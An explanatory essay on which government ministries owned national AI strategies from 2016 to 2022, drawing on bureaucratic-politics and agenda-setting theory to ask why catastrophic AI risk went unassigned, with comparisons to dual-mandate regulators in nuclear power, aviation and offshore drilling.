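# Which ministries owned AI policy before 2023, and how that shaped the questions governments asked

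## Who handled AI policy in governments from 2016 to 2022

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a text or choosing a route. Governments have funded AI research since the 1950s, but few treated AI as a policy subject of its own before about 2016. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 68 countries that had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2022. A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from the technology and how it plans to get it.

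In most of the cases below, offices that already handled business, science or digital affairs wrote the government AI strategies. No government is on record as having made an agency responsible for the risks of AI powerful enough to transform society. To judge whether the choice of office affected the questions officials asked, we first need to define a few terms and set out which office was responsible for what.

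### Terms

An office's *remit* is the set of tasks and subjects that a law, a minister or a founding document formally assigns to it, and so the questions that others expect it to answer. *AI policies and initiatives*, a 2019 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes two examples. In June 2017 an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry produced 15 rules for self-driving cars, after considering at length how a car should choose between human lives in a crash. A month later Japan's communications ministry published nine principles for AI developers, the first of which was to pay attention to how well AI systems connect and work with one another. Each ministry had asked about the part of AI related to its own field. But the Japanese list also included a principle on keeping AI systems controllable, so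 a remit can influence which questions a ministry asks without fully determining them.

*Ownership* is the broader term and means recognised responsibility for a subject. The owner drafts the papers, answers questions and takes the blame for failure. When a subject or risk involves several ministries, governments often name one of them the *lead department*. For example, a health ministry might lead on pandemics even though schools, borders and the army are also involved. A *sponsor department* funds an advisory body, staffs it or approves its programme of work. Such a body can give independent advice and still depend on its sponsor for money and topics.

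*Narrow AI* means systems built for particular tasks, such as scoring loan applications or reading X-rays. Most policy documents before 2023 were about this kind. *General AI*, which official texts also call strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. *Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The last two overlap, but transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by the tasks it can do, so a government that sets general AI aside as too remote has not yet addressed transformative AI.

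### Nine governments and their first strategies

The table lists the main owners of AI policy in nine governments (counting the European Union as one) and the first national document devoted to AI that each issued. Most of the dates come from the OECD. Much of the detail on offices comes from *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), which drew on a database of policies from over 60 countries and on talks by the officials in charge.

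| Government | Main owners of AI policy, 2016–2022 | First strategy | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House science office; White House budget office; Commerce Department's standards institute | National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, 2016 | National Science and Technology Council (White House) |
| United Kingdom | Business department and digital department, through a joint Office for AI | AI Sector Deal, April 2018 | The same two departments |
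| European Union | European Commission's digital directorate-general (DG CONNECT) | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, April 2018 | European Commission |
| China | Science ministry; industry ministry; cyberspace regulator; planning commission | Three-year AI plan, May 2016; Next Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | The four bodies jointly (2016); State Council (2017) |
| Canada | Innovation, science and economic development department | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, March 2017 | Federal government, with a non-profit research institute in charge of delivery |
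| Japan | Cabinet Office; communications ministry | AI Technology Strategy, March 2017 | Strategic Council for AI Technology, a Cabinet Office creation |
| Germany | Ministries for research, economic affairs and labour | AI Strategy, December 2018 | The three ministries jointly |
| India | NITI Aayog, the government's planning body | National Strategy for AI, June 2018 | NITI Aayog |
| Singapore | Smart Nation office; media and communications authority; National Research Foundation | National AI Strategy, November 2019 | Smart Nation office |

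The evidence for two rows is thinner. India's issuer comes from the reference list of *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), and Singapore's date and issuer come from ailab.world's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, a web directory. Sources also disagree about which country had the first national AI strategy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Canada as the first, while *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) starts with the American research plan of 2016. The answer depends on whether a research plan counts as a strategy.

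In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy oversaw the national AI strategy (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021, *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*). In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, which gave other agencies a larger role. It called for research funding, access to federal data and computing, guidance on regulation and technical standards, training for workers, and open markets abroad for American AI firms. The Office of Management and Budget was responsible for the guidance for regulators, and also asked the public what federal data AI researchers needed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, was responsible for technical standards. In January 2021, the White House opened a National AI Initiative Office to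 coordinate research and policy across agencies. The OECD notes that this office was inside the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

British AI policy grew out of industrial strategy. A digital strategy published in March 2017 presented AI as a way to grow the digital economy, and that November's industrial strategy made it one of four "Grand Challenges". The Sector Deal followed, with £950 million for skills, adoption and data. The government's digital and business departments set up a joint unit, the Office for AI, to carry out the Sector Deal and drive adoption. A separate advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, handled most ethical questions. No British document was titled "National AI Strategy" until September 2021.

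At the European Commission, AI policy was the responsibility of DG CONNECT, the department for digital affairs, which had a unit for robotics and AI. The Commission's paper of April 2018 had three priorities: industrial and technological capacity, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. Two months later, the Commission set up an expert group to draft ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments that would make Europe more competitive. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and civic groups, had a much looser remit and had already considered a wider range of issues. In May 2017 it listed 12 areas where AI raised concerns for society, and the OECD's summary of the list includes warfare and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The committee had no AI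 industry to promote, no programme to run and no power to act on its list.

China's AI plan of May 2016 came from four bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission), the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator). It aimed for an AI market worth 15 billion US dollars by 2018. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a larger target of a one-trillion-yuan industry by 2030. Some of the same bodies later divided the regulation of algorithms among themselves.

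The remaining rows are more varied. Canada committed 125 million Canadian dollars and had the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, an independent non-profit, deliver its strategy. The strategy was therefore mostly about researchers and laboratories, though one of its four goals was leadership in thinking about AI's economic, ethical and legal implications. Galindo-Romero and colleagues report that the advisory council Canada added in 2019 formed two working groups, one on commercialisation and one on public awareness. Japan's Cabinet Office created its strategic council in 2016 to promote research and business applications. India's planners chose to focus on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Germany is the only government in the table that gave a labour ministry a share of the strategy from the start.

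### What the strategies aimed at

Most comparisons of the strategies find that economic aims were among the top priorities. The OECD concluded in 2019 that many national initiatives focused on using AI for productivity and competitiveness. Its method may have influenced that finding, because it sorted the priorities partly by economist Michael Porter's scheme for explaining national competitive advantage, which would tend to emphasize competitiveness. But later work using other methods supports the same conclusion.

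In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu (2021) examined 12 strategies from 2017 to 2019, the sample closest to the period. All proposed to industrialise AI through programmes for particular sectors and to get small firms to use it. All but the American and Chinese strategies stressed ethical principles, and the strategies as a group favoured such principles over binding rules. Only China, France and the United States referred to military interests. Radu also found that company representatives often played a driving role in the drafting. South Korea's committee on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" had 25 members from the private sector and five from government. This makes it harder to argue that the choice of ministry shaped the questions governments asked, since the same industrial slant could have come from the people the ministries invited in.

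Faveri and Bhasin studied the largest of these samples, coding the goals, approaches and principles of 74 national and three regional strategies. Of the 74 national strategies, 71 supported national AI research and 68 supported the ethical use of AI. The strategies converged strongly on economic competitiveness but differed on public participation and on whether human rights were a goal. The sample extends past 2022 to the end of 2025, and the later strategies may have raised the ethics figure.

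Two further studies are less useful for understanding policy aims than their size suggests. Singh and colleagues ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, on the plans of 54 countries and a wider set of 213 documents. The five main topics in the documents were data and governance, education and training, the economy, contracts, and transport. A model with so few topics would miss a subject that takes up only a page here and there, so the absence of catastrophic risk from the list is weak evidence that nobody wrote about it. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, report that strategies commonly matched their ethical aims poorly with regulation, while the more coherent ones tied competitiveness closely to innovation funding. They give their sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so it would be unwise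 to rely on the result.

In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) classified 1,829 policy measures from 22 countries and the EU by whether the state intervened strongly or weakly and whether it sought to stimulate AI or contain its risks. They found that how far each government took responsibility for AI's effects on society was largely independent of its mix of measures. This gives some reason to doubt that governments that promote an industry stop asking about its effects. However, the study doesn't test whether it mattered which ministry owned AI policy, because it compares governments rather than ministries.

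Testing whether the table is typical would require a count of lead ministries across many countries, and no comparative study appears to have made one. Galindo-Romero and colleagues come nearest, naming three kinds of existing ministry that most often drove the creation of AI strategies: those for information technology and communications, those for economics or finance, and those for education, science and innovation. They don't say how many countries fall under each, and they add that at least ten countries split the coordination of AI policy between ministries. Some countries outside the table fit their description. Brazil's science and communications ministry led its strategy, and *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) lists the economic affairs ministry as issuer in the Netherlands and the science ministry in Spain. Others fit it badly. France coordinated AI policy from the Prime Minister's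 Office, the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI, and Israel's drafting team included the defence ministry and the national cyber directorate. The table therefore supports statements about nine governments, most of them large or rich, but doesn't show what share of the 68 countries with strategies made the same choice.

### International bodies

International organisations also took up AI through existing committees and meetings. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy set up a group of more than 50 experts in May 2018. Their work fed into the OECD's recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on the subject, to which 42 governments adhered in May 2019. In the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, the ministers for information and communications technology discussed AI principles at Takamatsu in April 2016, on a proposal from Japan's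 communications minister. Industry ministers joined them at Turin in 2017, and innovation ministers discussed AI in Montreal in 2018. At UNESCO, the UN's body for education, science and culture, a standing commission on the ethics of science reported on robotics in 2017, and member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began with a 2017 recommendation from its Parliamentary Assembly on AI and human rights. In December 2018 its commission for the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter for the use of AI in courts.

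## How ownership can decide which questions are asked: bureaucratic politics and agenda-setting

Almost every body that took up AI between 2016 and 2022 already had another purpose, such as economic growth, scientific research or the running of courts. It is hardly surprising that an industry ministry asked how AI could help industry. The more interesting claim concerns what such ministries left out. It holds that ownership helps to explain why governments seldom asked about *catastrophic AI risk*, the risk that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The claim depends on four premises:

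1. Officials spend most of their time on tasks that somebody has assigned to them.
2. Those tasks follow from the purpose of the ministry that employs them.
3. The ministries that owned AI existed to promote growth, digital markets and research.
4. No other office had the task of studying catastrophic AI risk.

If all four are true, few officials had a reason to ask about catastrophic AI risk, and when somebody raised it, nobody had the job of following it up. Political scientists, economists and sociologists worked out most of the ideas behind this argument decades before governments had AI policies. Their theories support it imperfectly, and their books contain some of the best objections to it.

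### Officials and their tasks

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that it is misleading to treat a government as a single person weighing options. Much of what a government does comes from large organisations following their routines, and much of the rest comes from bargaining between officials whose posts give them different concerns. In one of his examples, an American intelligence committee decided on 4 October 1962 to photograph western Cuba from the air, but the flight that found the Soviet missiles did not take off until 14 October. Neither the Central Intelligence Agency nor the Air Force opposed looking for missiles, but they had spent part of the interval arguing over which of them should make the flight.

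James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that an agency's official goals are usually too vague to explain what its staff do day to day, and that their tasks explain much more. He also noticed that agencies put less energy into work that doesn't fit their idea of the job. American diplomats, for instance, saw their job as reporting and negotiating, and the State Department was slow to take embassy security as seriously.

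Officials often fail to do even what the law assigns to them. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether American agencies had carried out 45 requirements in two executive orders and one statute on AI. They could confirm fewer than 40 per cent from public records in late 2022. About 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to submit a plan on regulating AI in their field had not done so. Some agencies may have complied without telling the public, though several of the requirements were to publish something.

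Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. Formally assigning a task is therefore not enough to get it done. Officials seem to spend their time on the assigned tasks that come with staff, a deadline and a superior who will ask about the result, and the premise is easier to defend if it is limited to those tasks.

Some officials also work on things nobody asked for. The economist Anthony Downs sorted officials by motive in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) and called one type "zealots", people who push a favoured policy whether or not it helps their careers. One zealot can raise a question, but following it up usually takes colleagues and a budget. This exception therefore counts more against the claim that officials rarely asked than against the claim that they rarely followed up.

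### Ministries and their purposes

Morten Egeberg, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in *The Impact of Bureaucratic Structure on Policy Making* (1999) that an organisation's structure does much to determine what its officials attend to, since they cannot attend to everything. Structure affects which papers reach an official's desk, whom she meets and what her superiors count as good work. The way a government divides responsibilities among ministries therefore affects what officials notice, so an official in an industry ministry will see different papers about a factory than an official in an environment ministry.

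Egeberg also pointed out that when one unit handles two conflicting concerns, its own staff have to find a compromise, but when each concern belongs to a different ministry, the conflict tends to reach ministers. AI arguably presented a third case, in which a ministry was responsible for growth but no office was responsible for catastrophic risk. There is then no conflict to settle at any level, and ministers may never learn that there was something to decide.

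But ministries rarely have just one purpose. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which shared Britain's Office for AI, also handled civil nuclear power and climate change, so it employed people who worked on unlikely accidents and on damage several decades away. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*, a set of proposals for British policy, used civil nuclear safety as its model for AI safety, so the department already had some of the relevant experience.

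This is a serious problem for the premise as stated, because a ministry's general purpose can't explain why its AI staff passed over catastrophic risk if its energy staff dealt with such risks every week. The purpose of the particular unit might explain it, since the Office for AI was there to promote adoption. On this reading, a small team's remit is often the one that matters, and we learn less from knowing the team's department than the original argument implied.

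### Which came first, the ministry or the view of AI?

The premise about growth, digital markets and research is the best documented of the four, at least for the large governments, but it may not explain why governments asked the questions they did. They may have given AI to economic ministries because they already thought of it as an economic subject. In that case, the same view led the ministries to ask about growth, and giving the job to another ministry would have changed little.

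*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, gives good reason to take this idea seriously. The book uses *policy image* for the prevailing understanding, among the public and officials, of what kind of problem a subject is, and *venue* for an institution with authority to decide on it, such as a ministry, a committee or a court. Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. After the Second World War, a small circle around the Atomic Energy Commission and one congressional committee ran the policy, and most people associated the technology with progress and cheap electricity. From the late 1960s, critics took their safety concerns to the courts, state regulators and other committees in Congress. Each new venue was more receptive to the critics, which made the technology look more dangerous, and that perception drew in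 more venues. The image and the venue each helped change the other.

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield used "ownership" more broadly and came closer to treating it as a cause. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving, the owner of a problem is whoever can shape how the public defines it. For a long time Americans blamed road deaths mainly on bad drivers, rather than on the design of cars or the lack of any other way home from a bar. Gusfield traced this partly to the organisations with authority over the subject. He also distinguished between what causes a problem and who has to do something about it. A digital ministry, for example, might accept that AI can cause unemployment but still regard unemployment as the labour ministry's business.

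Gusfield's account and the sceptical one fit early AI policy about equally well, because in most countries the economic view of AI took hold within a year or two of an economic ministry taking charge of the policy. Telling the two accounts apart would require a case where the ministry in charge or its task changed while the general view of AI stayed the same, or the reverse.

### The missing task

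Downs described the subjects of government as territory. An agency decides alone in its heartland and has no say on foreign ground. He called the area between them no man's land, where several agencies have some influence and none dominates. Catastrophic AI risk looks like a no man's land. Science ministries knew the researchers, defence ministries knew about weapons and emergency planners knew about disasters, but none of them covered the whole subject.

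Why it stayed that way is less clear. Downs argued that agencies tend to expand, and that ambitious officials should be drawn to an unclaimed subject, especially one connected with a fashionable technology. Wilson thought that agency heads care more about autonomy than size, and that they often turn down tasks that bring blame or dependence on others. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for years. Wilson's view seems to fit better here. In 2019, an office that took on catastrophic AI risk would have gained little money, faced some ridicule, and never been able to prove that its work had prevented anything.

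The premise is also a universal negative, so a single counterexample could disprove it. Several bodies had remits broad enough to include superintelligence. The European Economic and Social Committee put it on its list of concerns in 2017, and chief scientists and national risk units could probably have studied it without asking permission. If an office was free to take up the question and didn't, the lack of an assignment can't fully explain why. One reply is that a broad remit doesn't direct a unit to any particular subject. A unit that may study any emergency has to choose, and it will tend to choose emergencies that have happened before or that a ministry is pressing it to consider. This seems partly right, but it still implies that such units made a choice.

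Governments may also have wanted the gap. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* examined 12 national strategies and found a strong preference for "functional indetermination", which means deliberately leaving open who does what. The finding is about roles shared between the state and companies, so it doesn't show that any government deliberately left catastrophic risk without a ministry. But it is a reason not to assume that every unassigned task was an oversight.

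### Questions from outside the ministries

The argument so far has been about officials, but journalists, academics and members of parliament can raise questions too. Catastrophic AI risk was not an obscure idea. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* notes that public discussion of AI had long been tied to superintelligence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards, and its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate on AI while politicians were relatively quiet. If Sweden is typical, the argument also needs to explain why a question common in newspapers can be rare in ministries.

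E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) argues that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts over others. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out," he wrote. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping disputes from starting. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, expect no one to agree with him, or know that the institution would shelve his proposal for good.

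These two works are about conflict, and they assume that somebody benefits when an issue stays off the agenda. That is possible for catastrophic AI risk before 2023, since AI companies and growth ministries both stood to gain from an optimistic view of the technology. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have suppressed the issue. It draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: problems that have caught people's attention, worked-out proposals, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and lobbying. A *policy window* opens when the three come together. Windows close quickly, and officials then take up whatever proposals are ready.

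Ownership could matter a great deal, because specialists in and around an agency often spend years preparing proposals, and a subject without an agency will probably have fewer ready. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) mentions the 2016 victory of the program AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, as an event that drew great attention to AI, especially in China. The proposals governments had ready at the time were research programmes and industrial plans. No ministry had a plan for monitoring dangerous AI, so it is hard to say what governments would have done with one.

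Perry and Uuk were among the first to apply Kingdon's ideas to catastrophic AI risk, in a conceptual essay with no new data. They argue that few groups have an incentive to organise around risks that are remote, abstract and uncertain, so officials feel little pressure from outside. They also borrow an example from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, that with more information we can learn how AIDS spreads, but not whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. Likewise, a ministry could learn more about AI without learning whether to treat it as a matter of industry or of public safety. They acknowledge leaving out several theories, including Baumgartner and Jones's, which gives the choice of venue the largest role.

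### Forbidden, unrewarded and unassigned questions

An official may stay silent on a question because it is forbidden, unrewarded or unassigned, among other reasons. A question is *forbidden* when someone with authority has ruled it out, or when staff reasonably expect to suffer for raising it. It is *unrewarded* when officials are free to ask but would gain nothing, because their superiors judge them on other work. It is *unassigned* when finding the answer is no one's job. Bachrach and Baratz's professor could be facing any of these. If he fears seeming disloyal, the subject is close to forbidden. If he expects to be in a minority of one, he gains nothing by speaking. If he expects the institution to shelve his proposal, there is no one to receive it.

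Each of these causes has a different remedy. Lifting a ban does nothing for a question that nobody has time for. Assigning a question does little without staff or attention, as the American agencies that ignored their legal duties on AI show. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* recommended that British assessments of catastrophic risk look at least 20 years ahead, and that the government make someone responsible for considering mitigation and preparation for each risk. This would have helped if a question had not been assigned to anyone, but not much if the only problem was that officials weren't rewarded for asking it.

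### An invented memo

Suppose that in 2019 a university researcher sends a five-page memo to a business ministry. The researcher argues that within a few decades companies may build AI systems that they can't correct or switch off. The researcher asks the ministry to find out which companies are working towards such systems, and to say which department would take the lead if a system went wrong. An official in the ministry's AI team reads the memo and finds it plausible.

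In one version of the story, the question is forbidden. She mentions it to the head of her unit, who tells her that the minister is about to announce an investment fund and that nobody is to circulate the memo. A historian might later find a deleted paragraph in a draft, or a retired official who remembered the conversation, but probably no written order.

In another version the head of the unit tells her to go ahead if she has time. Her objectives for the year are a survey of firms that use AI, a pilot scheme for sharing data and the briefing for a trade visit. She thanks the researcher and files the memo, meaning to come back to it. She is free to pursue the question, but only her other work counts towards her appraisal.

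Or suppose the head of the unit agrees that somebody should look into it. She sends the memo to the science ministry, which replies that it funds research and doesn't monitor companies, and suggests the emergency planners. They explain that they take on a risk once a ministry has put it forward and agreed to lead on it, and they ask which ministry that would be. A month later the memo is back on her desk. Everyone has behaved reasonably, and the historian would find friendly emails but no answer.

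If a member of parliament asked what the government was doing about the possible loss of control of AI, the response would help to tell these cases apart. If the subject were forbidden, the ministry would produce an evasive answer, and someone senior would check it. If it were merely unrewarded, the official would write a competent answer by the deadline and go back to her survey. If it were unassigned, the ministries would first argue about which of them had to reply.

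She might also have read the memo and concluded, on the merits, that the risk was too remote to act on. She would then have considered the question and reached an answer that was defensible in 2019. Perry and Uuk cite a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome from human-level machine intelligence. An official whose job is to promote AI could take this to mean that things will probably be fine, while an emergency planner, who routinely prepares for much less likely disasters, could take it as a reason to start work. So even a considered judgement that the risk isn't worth pursuing may depend partly on the official's remit.

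Real cases will be harder to separate than these. An unassigned question is usually unrewarded as well, because appraisals tend to count assigned work. A memo that was banned, one that was neglected and one that was never assigned to anyone can all leave no trace in the archives, so published documents alone are weak grounds for saying which happened.

### What studies of AI policy documents have found

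No study appears to have tested the argument about catastrophic risk directly. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) comes closest. It applies Kingdon's framework to 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the American government had listed as central to its AI policy. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

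Innovation was the most-mentioned theme in 40 of the documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four, although almost as many documents discussed ethics at some point (57) as discussed innovation (59). The most frequent "problem" was that the country might fail to realise the benefits of AI. Agencies often raised ethical concerns as a means of realising those benefits, wanting the public to trust AI because trust would speed up adoption. About 96 per cent of the references to events were to things like technical advances, military rivalry or adoption by industry, and hardly any were to scandals, disasters or protests. The documents barely mentioned the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

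Schiff analysed only problems that averaged more than one labelled passage per document. Sixteen met that threshold, and the closest to catastrophic risk were safety, misuse by hostile actors and value alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values. Although Schiff was not looking for catastrophic risk, this is fair evidence that the subject was rare in American documents, but it doesn't show why.

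One of Schiff's explanations is very close to Egeberg's. Most of the documents aimed to understand what AI meant for the agency's own field. Broad ethical commitments were prominent in government-wide documents but shrank when individual agencies took them up. The highway safety regulator could easily deal with the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars, but widespread inequality was outside its usual work. The armed forces asked whether operators could trust autonomous weapons and how to avoid civilian casualties. Schiff cites Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 work on the politics of AI regulation in the EU to support this explanation, and says that comparing government-wide and sectoral documents tentatively favours it.

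He gives equal weight to two rival explanations from Kingdon, and both would also apply to catastrophic risk. Officials prefer problems with a technical fix, and in 2019 nobody had a tested fix for the loss of control of an advanced AI system. They also avoid remedies that clash with prevailing values, as strict precautionary regulation would have in Washington under either party. If these explanations are right, a different owner would have faced the same obstacles.

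One of his findings is hard to explain with any simple theory of remits. Defence and intelligence bodies were unusually active on ethics, and an Air Force document warned that AI was not the solution to every problem. This would surprise someone who expected armed forces to care only about military advantage, but not someone who expected them to worry about lethal mistakes. Almost any behaviour can be attributed to a remit after the fact, so the theory is worth little unless its predictions are made beforehand. His study is also limited because one person did all the coding and the sample contains only documents that the government chose to list.

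*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, examines 49 documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies, think tanks and civil society groups. It analyses how each document frames AI policy, meaning what it presents as the problem and how it proposes to fix it. The documents expect the state both to promote AI and to make sure that someone reduces its risks. They are less specific about well-known difficulties, such as the danger that vested interests capture the process. A document can assign both jobs to "the state", but a government has to decide whether to give them to separate offices or to the same one. Ulnicane and colleagues treat the 49 documents largely as a group, but comparing them by type of author would be an easy first test of whether an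 organisation's remit affects how it frames AI policy.

Documents of this kind record only what an office was willing to publish. Interviews are better for learning what its staff considered and dropped, which one would need to know to tell whether a question was forbidden or just not assigned to them. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*, Paul combined a full sample of policy documents with interviews with policy experts at the European Commission. Few studies of AI policy have used both methods to examine which subjects officials left out.

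### Three predictions

If ownership shaped the questions, different owners should have asked different questions about AI. The best test is to compare two offices of one government in the same year. If governments chose economic owners only because everyone already saw AI as an economic subject, a defence ministry and a digital ministry in the same government should have asked much the same questions. Large differences between them would be evidence that ownership mattered, though some differences would be expected either way, because every office writes partly about its own equipment and staff.

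If the argument is right, questions raised outside an office's remit should have received no serious follow-up. A reasonable standard for follow-up is that, within about two years, the office had assigned the question to a named official, funded work on it or produced a second document that went further than the first. A passing reference is not enough, since every government can point to a paragraph that mentions a distant risk. Several cases in which an office met that standard on a subject well outside its remit would be strong evidence against the argument.

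Finally, a new task should bring new questions even if the ministry stays the same. This is the most useful of the three predictions because only the task changes. It also fits the British business department, where a unit's particular work seemed to matter more than the department's overall purpose. But governments usually create new tasks after something has changed their minds, such as a scandal or a striking new product, and that event could have prompted the new questions by itself. The order of events is therefore important. If officials were already asking about catastrophic risk before anyone gave them the job, their interest probably led to the job. The evidence for the prediction is stronger if the questions came afterwards, and strongest if the new staff went on to ask things that the ministers who appointed them had not thought of.

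## Promoting and overseeing AI from the same office

Most of the ministries responsible for AI policy before 2023 wanted the industry to grow, and some also had to consider the harm it could do. An office that must both promote an industry and oversee its risks has a *dual mandate*. Critics argue that promotion usually takes priority in such offices, so questions about risk get less attention than they would in an office with nothing to promote. American governments have given offices a dual mandate in several other industries and later tried to end the arrangement, and those cases provide a longer record for testing the argument than AI policy does.

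### Dual mandate and regulatory capture

A dual mandate differs from *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to dominate an office whose only duty is to oversee it, and the office stops doing its job. Under a dual mandate, safety may suffer even when staff follow the law, because the law also requires them to help the industry. Limits on officials taking jobs in the industry might reduce capture, but they would not remove the conflict in a dual mandate, which honest replacements would also face.

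The two problems can occur together. Carrigan's dissertation on American regulators with additional duties, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), notes that critics of the offshore-drilling agency made both complaints, saying that its work in developing oil and gas had brought it too close to the oil companies. Critics said much the same of Japan's nuclear regulator, which was part of the economy ministry at the time of the Fukushima meltdown in 2011. The ministry also promoted nuclear power.

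### Why a warning can cost more than silence

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) uses economic theory to explain why agencies neglect some of their duties. An agency works for a principal, in Biber's account mainly Congress, which can't watch everything the agency does and so rewards what it can measure. Biber predicts that when work on one task makes another harder, and only one of them is easy to measure, the agency will do too little of the other. This can happen even if the officials share the principal's aims and no company has influenced them.

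His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber and also look after wildlife, water and recreation. Superiors judged field staff by whether they met timber quotas, part of the budget came from timber sales, and most recruits had trained as foresters when the profession concentrated on timber. The Service was slow to develop measures of its other goals, even after Congress asked for more balance in laws it passed in 1960 and 1976. But members of Congress also pressed the Service to log more, so it wasn't simply ignoring Congress.

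In an office that promotes a new technology, the process might go like this:

1. Superiors want to know whether the office is succeeding, and they can easily count investment, jobs and new firms. They can't count disasters that didn't happen.
2. The minister wants something to announce. An investment fund makes a better speech than a study of how the industry might cause a catastrophe.
3. The staff spend their weeks with companies and researchers who want the policy to succeed, and hear more about skill shortages than about danger.
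4. When a better job comes up, the official who set up the fund has more to show for her time than a colleague who spent it looking for risks.

Suppose an official in this office comes across a serious risk. A warning could delay an announcement, annoy her contacts and imply that her colleagues have been promoting something dangerous. Staying silent hurts her only if the disaster happens, she is still in her post, and somebody can show that she knew. If she thinks the chance of all three is one in a hundred, speaking up is better for her career only if the blame would be more than a hundred times as bad as the trouble from the warning. Many officials would speak up anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. But an office that relies on this will probably get fewer warnings than one that pays people to look for risks.

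### Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both developed civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. It tried to separate the two jobs internally, appointing a director of regulation in 1961 and moving the regulatory staff to another site in 1963, but criticism grew. Its best-known lapse concerned emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor core with water if the normal supply fails. Small-scale tests around 1970 suggested that the water might not reach the core, and public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the Commission's own experts doubted its safety standards. In 1974 Congress split the Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for safety, and an agency for energy research and development.

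It is hard to show that the split made reactors safer. Many staff from the old agency moved to the new regulator, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that some of the agency's promotional outlook had survived there. Safety practices changed a good deal in the following years, but the accident explains this better than the reorganisation five years earlier.

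The Federal Aviation Administration once had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. Federal accident investigators had asked for smoke detection and fire suppression in holds of that type after a fire in 1988, but the agency had judged the cost too high. Congress removed the promotional duty later in 1996, and the agency required the equipment in 1998, though the crash alone could explain the new rule.

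Congress changed less than it might seem. It left the safety staff where they were, and the law as it stood in 2000, which Biber quotes, still required the agency's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The change also did not prevent serious lapses. The agency had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This delegation looks more like dependence on the industry than a conflict between two duties.

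The Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Its consultants warned that the devices meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a runaway well might fail in deep water. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people shortly after workers misread a pressure test that the agency's rules did not require. Within about a month, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the agency, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

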